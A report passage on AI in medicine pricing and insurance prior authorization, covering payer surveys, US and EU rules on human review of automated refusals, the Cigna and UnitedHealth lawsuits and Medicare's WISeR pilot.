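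Evidence about public buyers is also thin. Gardiner, Maladwala and Foden, in *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Payer Decision Making*, reviewed public documents from thirteen markets and found that payers' use of AI was generally in its infancy. The specific examples in their summary concern literature reviews and study selection, not negotiation. CMS's fact sheet on the 2027 prices describes the agency's literature searches, meetings and offers without mentioning AI. Negotiators could still be using AI privately, for example by asking a chatbot to help them prepare for a meeting, without any public document recording it.

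### Forecasts that learn from list prices

Confidential discounts can make price forecasts look far more accurate than they are. Suppose a medicine has a list price of €1,000 but the payer secretly pays €600. A program trained on list prices might predict €950. Its developer would report an error of 5%, although the prediction is 58% above what the payer actually paid. More data or a better model would not solve this if the data still contained only list prices.

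Medicare drug prices before and after rebates can differ widely. The 15 drugs with negotiated prices for 2027 cost Medicare drug plans $42.5 billion in 2024 before rebates. CMS estimates that the negotiated prices would have saved $12 billion that year, or about 44% of the net cost. That implies a net cost of roughly $27 billion, so rebates and similar payments had already returned more than a third of the cost before rebates. These payments also explain much of the difference between the 44% saving and the average reduction from list price, which Manatt puts at 62%.

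Those totals cover 15 drugs, so they cannot show the rebate on any single drug. Subtracting a third from every list price would improve some predictions and worsen others.

Some organisations have better price data than others. CMS can use the net prices that Medicare's plans pay for competing drugs. A multinational company knows what each country pays for its own products but not what its rivals charge. A small country's payer may know only its own agreements. If all three bought the same forecasting software, CMS and the company could improve it with private data the small payer lacks. A forecast should therefore come with a note of whether its prices are list or net, and which countries they come from, so that a reviewer can interpret the predicted price.

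### Forecasts that learn from past bargaining power

A program trained entirely on real net prices could still reinforce a country's weak bargaining position. Suppose a large country pays €500 for a type of drug and a small one pays €800, because companies lose little by walking away from the small market. The program learns this pattern and predicts that the small country will pay €800 for the next drug of the same type. The prediction may well be accurate, but if the country's negotiators treat €800 as a fair price, they will stop trying to get a lower one, and the new agreement will add to the evidence that €800 is normal.

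Software that imitates appraisal committees has the same weakness. In price negotiations, the past may also be a poor guide because governments can change the balance of power. A program trained on US prices from before 2022 would have learned from a market in which Medicare could not negotiate directly, with no example of the negotiations that later cut the net cost of selected drugs by an estimated 22% to 45%.

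The same data could help weaker buyers. If the small country's negotiators knew that their neighbour paid €500, they would have an argument for a lower price. A program could look for such gaps between similar countries instead of predicting that they will continue. Payers would have to share prices that their contracts often require them to keep secret, and companies would have good reason to resist. Companies might also offer smaller discounts in rich countries if poorer ones could demand the same price.

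People also learn from past prices, and CMS deliberately uses negotiated prices in later offers. But an official who uses an old price can explain why it is still relevant, and the company can dispute that explanation. A forecast would be open to the same challenge only if its user could see which earlier cases influenced it most.

### The OPEN Health survey

Surveys of payers about AI in pricing mostly come from consultancies that advise drug companies. In November 2025, one of them, OPEN Health, presented a survey of six payers: two from Italy and one each from France, Germany, Spain and the US. The study, *AI for Pricing Reimbursement* by Torres Ames, Arcà and colleagues, also included two in-depth interviews, one in France and one in Italy. Its purpose was to advise companies on when to use AI in their pricing and reimbursement materials.

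The payers thought AI could help with price predictions, evidence synthesis and budget impact analysis, which estimates a new medicine's total cost to a payer. They did not think it suitable for the subjective parts of negotiation, such as political and contextual factors, and saw limited use for it in negotiation decisions. They considered human oversight essential even for companies' internal work, including price predictions and competitor analysis. Their main worries were bias, a lack of transparency and a smaller role for human expertise.

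This division between prediction and negotiation is hard to maintain in practice, though it seems sensible. A predicted price can become the negotiator's target. The prediction may also hide the political part of the decision, for example if the software learned that governments pay more for cancer drugs before elections. The payers were willing to accept a forecast as preparation, but the summary does not specify how a person should keep it from influencing the negotiation.

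In an earlier OPEN Health study, which Arcà and colleagues presented in May 2025, participants from countries where budgets dominate pricing, such as Italy and Spain, gave priority to using AI in price negotiations. Those from the US were interested in competitor intelligence and prices that change with market conditions. Half of the six payers in the November survey came from Italy and Spain, yet the six saw limited use for AI in negotiation decisions. Perhaps payers want help preparing for a negotiation but don't want software to decide its outcome. The results may also differ simply because the studies asked different people, which is quite likely with samples this small.

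### Larger and newer surveys

The consultancy Genesis Research Group has since surveyed more payers. In November 2026 it presented *Current and Future Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by European Payers* (Coste, Sigurðardóttir and colleagues), which covers 15 people, three each from France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK. Thirteen of the 15 thought AI could improve assessment decisions, and 13 reported that committees were exploring AI or had partly adopted it. A third expected wide use within three years. Respondents expected AI to do mainly operational work, such as reviewing evidence, rather than the final deliberation.

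US payers were more enthusiastic. In a Genesis survey from May 2026, all 14 respondents thought AI could improve their decisions, and 64% expected wide use within three years (Hutcheson, Sigurðardóttir and colleagues, *US Payer Current and Future Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*). The benefits they listed included better data analysis for contracts and for managing lists of covered drugs, which brings AI close to price negotiation. In all, 72% were either exploring AI or had partly adopted it, but the survey combines the two groups, so the figure could include both insurers that have only watched a demonstration and insurers that run every contract through a program.

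*US Payer Perspectives on Drug Manufacturer Readiness for Artificial Intelligence*, by Hutcheson, Sigurðardóttir and colleagues, reports that only two of 14 US payers had a written policy on how drug companies may use AI in their submissions. Five were developing one, and seven had none and did not expect to write one. Yet the payers considered it unacceptable for companies to use AI to extrapolate data or draw clinical conclusions. A company dealing with one of the seven would have to guess at the payer's limits, and the payer would have difficulty enforcing them.

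In *Artificial Intelligence in Health Technology Assessment*, Yosef, Merchant and colleagues at NICE reviewed expert recommendations and found calls for assessment bodies to publish guidance on methods and specify what companies should document. This fits with the shortage of written policies among US payers, though the review covers assessment in general, not price negotiation.

### What stated acceptance cannot prove

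All the surveys are small. Thirteen of the 15 European payers answered favourably, which would be compatible with a true share of about 62% to 96% if they were a random sample. They were not, because Genesis chose people who described themselves as knowledgeable about AI in this field. They can describe current practice better than most, but they may also be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. Both firms are consultancies that help companies adopt AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, although both reported payers' doubts.

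Payers who approve of price prediction with human oversight may have very different amounts of checking in mind. Their approval also isn't evidence that the predictions are accurate or that a negotiator would notice an inaccurate one.

Payers may also act differently from how they answer surveys. A payer who accepts AI in principle might distrust a particular forecast because it came from the company they are negotiating with. Another who objects to AI in negotiations might use it anyway when a deadline is close. Researchers could test the first possibility by giving payers identical pricing dossiers, telling half of them that AI had helped to prepare the forecasts, and comparing the prices they were willing to pay. They could test oversight by planting an error in the forecast, such as a list price labelled as a net price, and checking whether payers notice it.

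## Insurers' decisions on individual patients: laws, audits and court records

Even after a payer agrees to cover a medicine, a patient may need the payer's permission to receive it. Laws, court files and official records, mostly from the United States, show how payers use software in these decisions. Unlike surveys of payers' opinions, they document real decisions. But the best-known disputes are about procedures, tests and nursing care, so they are only indirect evidence about medicines.

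### How software handles a request for a medicine

Suppose a US insurer covers the invented medicine only if a specialist has confirmed the diagnosis, the dose is within the licence, and the patient has taken an older drug for three months or could not tolerate it. The last condition is a form of step therapy, which requires patients to try another treatment first.

The doctor's office sends a form and supporting notes. Software compares the diagnosis code with the insurer's list, the dose with the limit, and the patient's pharmacy claims with the step-therapy condition. The software can approve the request within seconds if everything matches, or ask for any missing document. If a condition appears unmet, it sends the request to a pharmacist, who can approve it or pass it to a doctor for a possible refusal.

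Suppose the patient stopped the older drug after four days because of a rash. The claims show a single purchase, so the program marks the three-month condition as unmet, but the doctor's letter explains the rash. A pharmacist who opens the letter will approve the request, while one who sees only "step therapy not met" may recommend refusing it. The same can happen to a patient who took the older drug under a previous insurer, because the new insurer has no record of it.

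A language model could read the letter and find the mention of the rash, but it might also misread a date or a negative. If the program has learned from past decisions instead of following written conditions, it may give the pharmacist only a score, leaving her to work out what the problem might be.

### Why software may approve but not refuse

Many US rules treat approvals and refusals differently. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits, a clinician must review a request before the plan refuses any part of it as not medically necessary, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation. The regulation doesn't require the same review for approvals.

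A common argument for such rules, made in a statement on the California Senate website in support of that state's law, is that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history and needs". This is also true when an algorithm approves a request, and the insurer's own doctor has usually never met the patient either. But an approval follows the judgment of a doctor who has examined the patient, whereas nobody who knows the patient has endorsed a refusal.

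Automating approvals also frees time for the harder cases. If 700 of 1,000 requests plainly meet every condition and a clinician needs ten minutes per request, automating those 700 approvals cuts review time from about 167 hours to 50. The insurer could use some of the saved time for longer reviews, though the Medicare Advantage rule doesn't require it to.

Wrong approvals can still do harm. The new medicine might interact dangerously with another drug the patient takes, or the insurer might pay for a treatment that will not work. Appeals will not reveal these mistakes, so insurers should check a random sample of automated approvals.

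The distinction is also weaker in practice. If software approves every request it classifies as acceptable, the clinician sees only the requests it didn't approve, and knows this before reading them. The software has in effect recommended refusal, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that some reviewers will follow that recommendation.

### What US laws require of the reviewer

The table compares the two main federal rules with the laws of California and Arizona.

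| Rule | Who must review a refusal | What the reviewer must consider | What it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Licensed physician or other suitable health professional | Patient's history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes | Private Medicare plans | CMS, which can fine a plan or stop it enrolling members |
| Medicare Part D | The same | Medicare's coverage criteria | Medicines from pharmacies | CMS |
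| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or health professional competent in the clinical issue | Requesting doctor's recommendation, patient's history and individual circumstances | Health plans and insurers under state regulation | State regulators; wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Own independent medical judgment | Insurers under state regulation | No penalty in the new section on prior authorization |

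Only the Medicare Part D rules deal specifically with medicines. According to FindLaw's copy, a clinician must review a case before the plan refuses it on medical grounds, as in Medicare Advantage. Each plan must also employ a physician as medical director, who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of all decisions about medical necessity, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. That includes approvals, so the director is accountable for them even if nobody reviewed them individually.

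If a patient appeals, someone who took no part in the original decision must review the appeal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) treats a missed appeal deadline as a refusal and requires the plan to send the case to an outside reviewer within 24 hours, so a plan cannot block a patient simply by not answering.

The Medicare Advantage rules come closest to regulating how a plan uses an algorithm. CMS told plans in a memo that they must base each decision on the person's circumstances. Plans may use software to help, but a decision that relied on a larger dataset instead of the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations and notes would break the rules. One insurer, The Health Plan, has a similar policy, which forbids refusals based solely on generalised inferences about patients with similar diagnoses.

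California's law, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The ban on delay matters because a program could otherwise leave a request unanswered without refusing it. The law also covers reviews during and after treatment. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* lists further duties on disclosure, discrimination and audits. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) leaves enforcement to the state's existing regulators of health plans and insurers.

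It is less clear whether California lets software approve requests alone. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) summarises the law as allowing only a licensed professional to determine medical necessity. Read literally, this would cover findings that treatment is necessary as well as findings that it is not. But the specific ban on software covers only denials, delays and changes, which suggests that legislators were mainly worried about those.

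Arizona's law took effect in July 2026, and the text that passed does not mention AI. An earlier version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have banned the use of AI to deny claims and prior authorizations on medical grounds. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary, the signed law instead requires the medical director to review each denial individually and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The Arizona Medical Association, which introduced the bill, still describes it in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker.

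The broader wording is useful because it also covers a recommendation from a consultant or a nurse. But "solely" is a weak limit, because a medical director who reads the software's summary and glances at one page of notes could argue that he relied on both. None of the provisions in the table sets a minimum review time or requires the insurer to log which documents the reviewer opened, although either would make that argument easier to test.

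Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas also passed limits in 2025, according to Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials*. Oklahoma has a stricter rule for appeals in its Medicaid managed care programme. The State of Oklahoma's *External medical review and clinical expertise* requires clinicians to decide these appeals without any automated review software. It also excludes anyone who worked on the first decision, and their subordinates. A rule like this gives patients one review that doesn't start from the software's answer, but only if they appeal.

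### Refusals and patients outside these laws

The federal rules and the two state laws concern refusals on medical grounds. An insurer can also turn down a request because the plan doesn't cover the medicine or because the form is incomplete. Neither reason necessarily involves a medical judgement, so software may be able to act on it without a clinician. If the request is marked incomplete, the patient with the rash is left without approval for the medicine at first, just as after a refusal.

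State laws also cover fewer people than their wording suggests. Many large US employers pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules, and federal standards override most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Two patients in the same state with insurance cards from the same company may therefore have different rights to a human review.

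The future of the state laws is also uncertain. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal a state statute, so insurers have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes. Arizona's law might survive even a federal ban on state AI rules, because it regulates what a medical director does without mentioning AI.

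### The Cigna and UnitedHealth cases

The case against the insurer Cigna shows that a required human review can involve very little scrutiny. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published in 2023 by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, was based on internal documents and interviews. Cigna's software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which the company considered the test or procedure acceptable. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches.

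According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. No one can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the software was making the decisions and the doctors were signing them. The software did this by simply matching codes, without any machine learning.

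Cigna disputed the account. It described the software as a way to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The reviews could still leave a patient with a bill. Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

Families of Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. The families allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for nursing-home stays against the advice of patients' doctors, and that more than 90% of the refusals that patients challenged were reversed. UnitedHealth says the program helps staff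 plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaces them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim depends partly on the insurer's promise, in plan documents, that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. An insurer that promises its members human review can therefore be sued for not providing it, even where no law on AI applies.

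At this stage of a US lawsuit, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the insurer's conduct would then be illegal. Neither ruling determined whether the insurer had done what the patients claimed, and no court had decided this as of spring 2025.

A US Senate subcommittee examined insurers' own records and reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews during that time, which is a good reason to investigate. It doesn't prove that software caused the rise, because the company may also have changed its criteria or received different requests.

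### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

The 90% reversal rate alleged in the lawsuit covers only refusals that were appealed, and the lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The overall error rate would be 0.18% if all the other refusals were correct and nearly 100% if they were all wrong. Appeals alone cannot show which is closer to the truth, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some of them are too ill to try.

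KFF's analysis of Medicare Advantage in 2023 found 3.2 million full or partial refusals. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of them, and insurers reversed 81.7% of those appealed. Insurers therefore reversed just under 10% of all refusals, but the data do not show how many of the rest should also have been reversed.

A reversal on appeal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. If the doctor sends the letter about the rash only with the appeal, the refusal was reasonable on the evidence the insurer had. The patient still faced a delay, but the remedy would be a clearer request for documents rather than a more careful reviewer.

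A random sample of refusals avoids most of these problems. The health department's inspector general took one from a week in June 2019, covering 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and had experts re-examine the files. Its 2022 report found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, which is a much better estimate of wrongful refusals than any appeal rate. The figure is old, though, and does not separate software errors from human ones. An insurer could review a random sample of its own refusals every month, along with a second sample of its automatic approvals.

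### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model tests AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare, which had seldom required prior authorization. Doctors could send requests from 5 January 2026 for treatment on or after 15 January, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot is due to last six years and covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* gives accounts from patients and companies in the pilot.

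In each state, a private company uses AI to help review prior authorization requests. Doctors can treat patients without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. A licensed clinician has to confirm every refusal, according to the National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026).

The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves. DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS does not believe this encourages refusals, because CMS monitors the companies and can cut their pay or remove them from the pilot. The EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the pilot's records, disagrees, based on those records. The companies are paid for the requests they refuse, unless a refusal is reversed on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce their pay by only 5–10%.

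A hypothetical example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands, and correctly refuses 1,000 requests, for $100,000. If it adds 200 doubtful refusals and patients overturn 40, it earns $116,000 for the 1,160 that stand. A 10% penalty reduces this to $104,400, which is still $4,400 more than it would have earned without the doubtful refusals. Only a larger penalty, more appeals or the threat of removal by CMS would deter the company.

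The EFF's records also show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its delays, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. By then patients had waited in pain, according to doctors' comments in the records. Having a clinician sign each refusal does not help patients whose requests go unanswered.

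In Ohio, the software was so far from ready that the company, Innovaccer, told CMS it would approve every request until the work was finished. This was the safest kind of failure for patients, but it meant that neither software nor people were checking for waste. The company could do this because the pilot requires a clinician only for refusals.

The figures from Texas are harder to interpret. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests received initial approval, rising to 84% after a physician's review. The reviewing physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass at first. They may have been correcting the software, which would show that human review was working. But the requesting doctors may also have sent in missing documents between the two stages, in which case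 the increase is weak evidence about either the software or the reviewers.

Cohere Health, the company in Texas, claims that its technology only automates approvals and never denies care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Even if this is literally true, the software can still have a lot of influence, because it determines which 38 requests must wait for a physician. CMS could measure that influence by adding some requests the software would have approved to the physicians' queue, without telling the physicians which ones, and comparing the refusal rates for the two groups.

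Use of the services that needed prior authorization fell after the pilot began. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country in a research letter in *JAMA*, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). From January to June 2026, relative to the other states, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the remaining services by 19.5%. The researchers saw no significant change in services that did not need authorization, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. This makes the pilot the likely cause.

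Neprash could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also combines the effect of AI with the effect of introducing prior authorization. Some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment to avoid the paperwork, and manual review of every request could have had the same effect. To isolate the effect of AI, CMS would need some states with prior authorization but no AI.

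CMS has begun to exempt doctors from review if they have made at least ten requests and had at least 90% approved, according to the National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). With so few requests, luck can affect who qualifies. A doctor who makes ten requests, each with a 62% chance of approval, would get at least nine approved about 6% of the time. At 84%, the Texas rate after a physician's review, it would be about 51%. Whether CMS counts initial or final approvals could therefore determine which doctors are exempt.

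Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it began. In June a House committee voted to cut off the pilot's funding, but by the end of that month no court had stopped the pilot. In a letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress also requested data that would settle some of the questions about Texas: the number of approvals, refusals and dismissals in each state, the main reasons for dismissal, and the appeal rate. Counting dismissals separately is sensible, because a company could otherwise lower its refusal rate by dismissing requests as incomplete.

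The pilot may eventually include medicines. A 2025 planning document in the EFF's records lists possible additions, including cancer treatment and medications without publicly available coverage criteria. Medications without public criteria would be a poor choice for automated review, because the patient's doctor cannot know what evidence to send and nobody outside the payer can check whether the software applied the criteria correctly.

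### Figures and deadlines for medicines

Public data on refusals of medicines are scarcer than data on refusals of procedures, partly because a 2024 CMS regulation that requires many payers to publish annual figures on prior authorization leaves out drugs. In April 2026, CMS (2026) proposed to extend the requirement to drugs. The first figures would appear in 2028 and cover 2027. Payers would also have to accept electronic requests for medicines from October 2027, and Medicaid programmes and insurers on the federal marketplace would have to give doctors a specific reason for each refusal.

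A specific reason for the refusal would help the patient with the rash, but only if it is the reason that determined the result. If the refusal read "no record of three months on the older drug", her doctor would know to send the letter, whereas "not medically necessary" would leave him guessing.

The proposal would also require marketplace insurers to answer standard requests for medicines within 72 hours and urgent ones within 24. Faster answers are good for patients, but an insurer that keeps the same number of pharmacists may meet the deadline by shortening each review. The published figures should therefore include the share of requests that software approved alone and the time that clinicians spent on the others. Without these, readers could not distinguish an insurer that reviewed requests carefully from one that let its software decide.

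Pharmacy benefit managers handle many of these requests, but the proposal does not bind them directly. The National Law Review's *CMS Proposes Major Changes to Drug Prior Authorization Processes* (2026) explains that the payer remains responsible for what benefit managers do on its behalf. To supervise its benefit manager, a payer would need a contract giving it access to the software's rules and the reviewers' records.

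TechTarget's *Payers face faster prior authorization approvals under CMS proposal* cites an insurance industry report of an 11% cut in prior authorizations, or 6.5 million, by companies that signed a 2025 pledge. The figure does not separate medicines from other care. Dropping a prior authorization requirement is the surest way to prevent wrongful refusals, and it costs insurers little for treatments they nearly always approve.

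### The European Union's AI Act

Unlike the US laws, the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI and sets the same requirements for all of them, whether the result is an approval or a refusal. Two items on the list concern health coverage. One is AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The other is AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

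A public sickness fund that used software to decide whether a patient may have the invented medicine would probably fall under the first item. It is less clear whether the list covers a private insurer that does the same. The list clearly includes calculating a customer's premium, but refusing to pay for her medicine is not pricing or, on an ordinary reading, risk assessment. Software that decides whether to cover her medicine could therefore face fewer requirements than software that sets her premium, even though it affects her treatment more immediately.

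Listing decisions appear to fall outside both items, because they concern a medicine and a population rather than one person's eligibility. An agency that used AI to recommend against a medicine for everyone would not be covered under either item, while a fund that used it to refuse the medicine to one patient probably would be. The Act's focus on individuals' rights explains the difference, but the agency's recommendation affects far more people.

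The Act also exempts some software that only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Software that checks whether a form is complete might qualify. The exemption does not cover software that profiles people, which includes evaluating their health from personal data, so a program that predicts whether a patient will benefit from the medicine could not qualify.

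Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

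Article 14 does not require a person to review every refusal. A fund could comply by having trained staff monitor the system and intervene when something looks wrong. US Medicare rules are stricter on this point, though Article 14 is more demanding about the conditions for review. Cigna's doctors met the formal requirement of a human decision, but it is difficult to see how anyone could interpret and question an output in 1.2 seconds.

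The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the start of these requirements for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027.

Under EU data protection law, patients already have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to a credit agency whose score strongly influenced whether banks would lend. The court treated the score itself as an automated decision, even though the bank made the final one. By the same reasoning, a health insurance fund whose staff nearly always followed the software's recommendation might not be able to claim that a person had decided.
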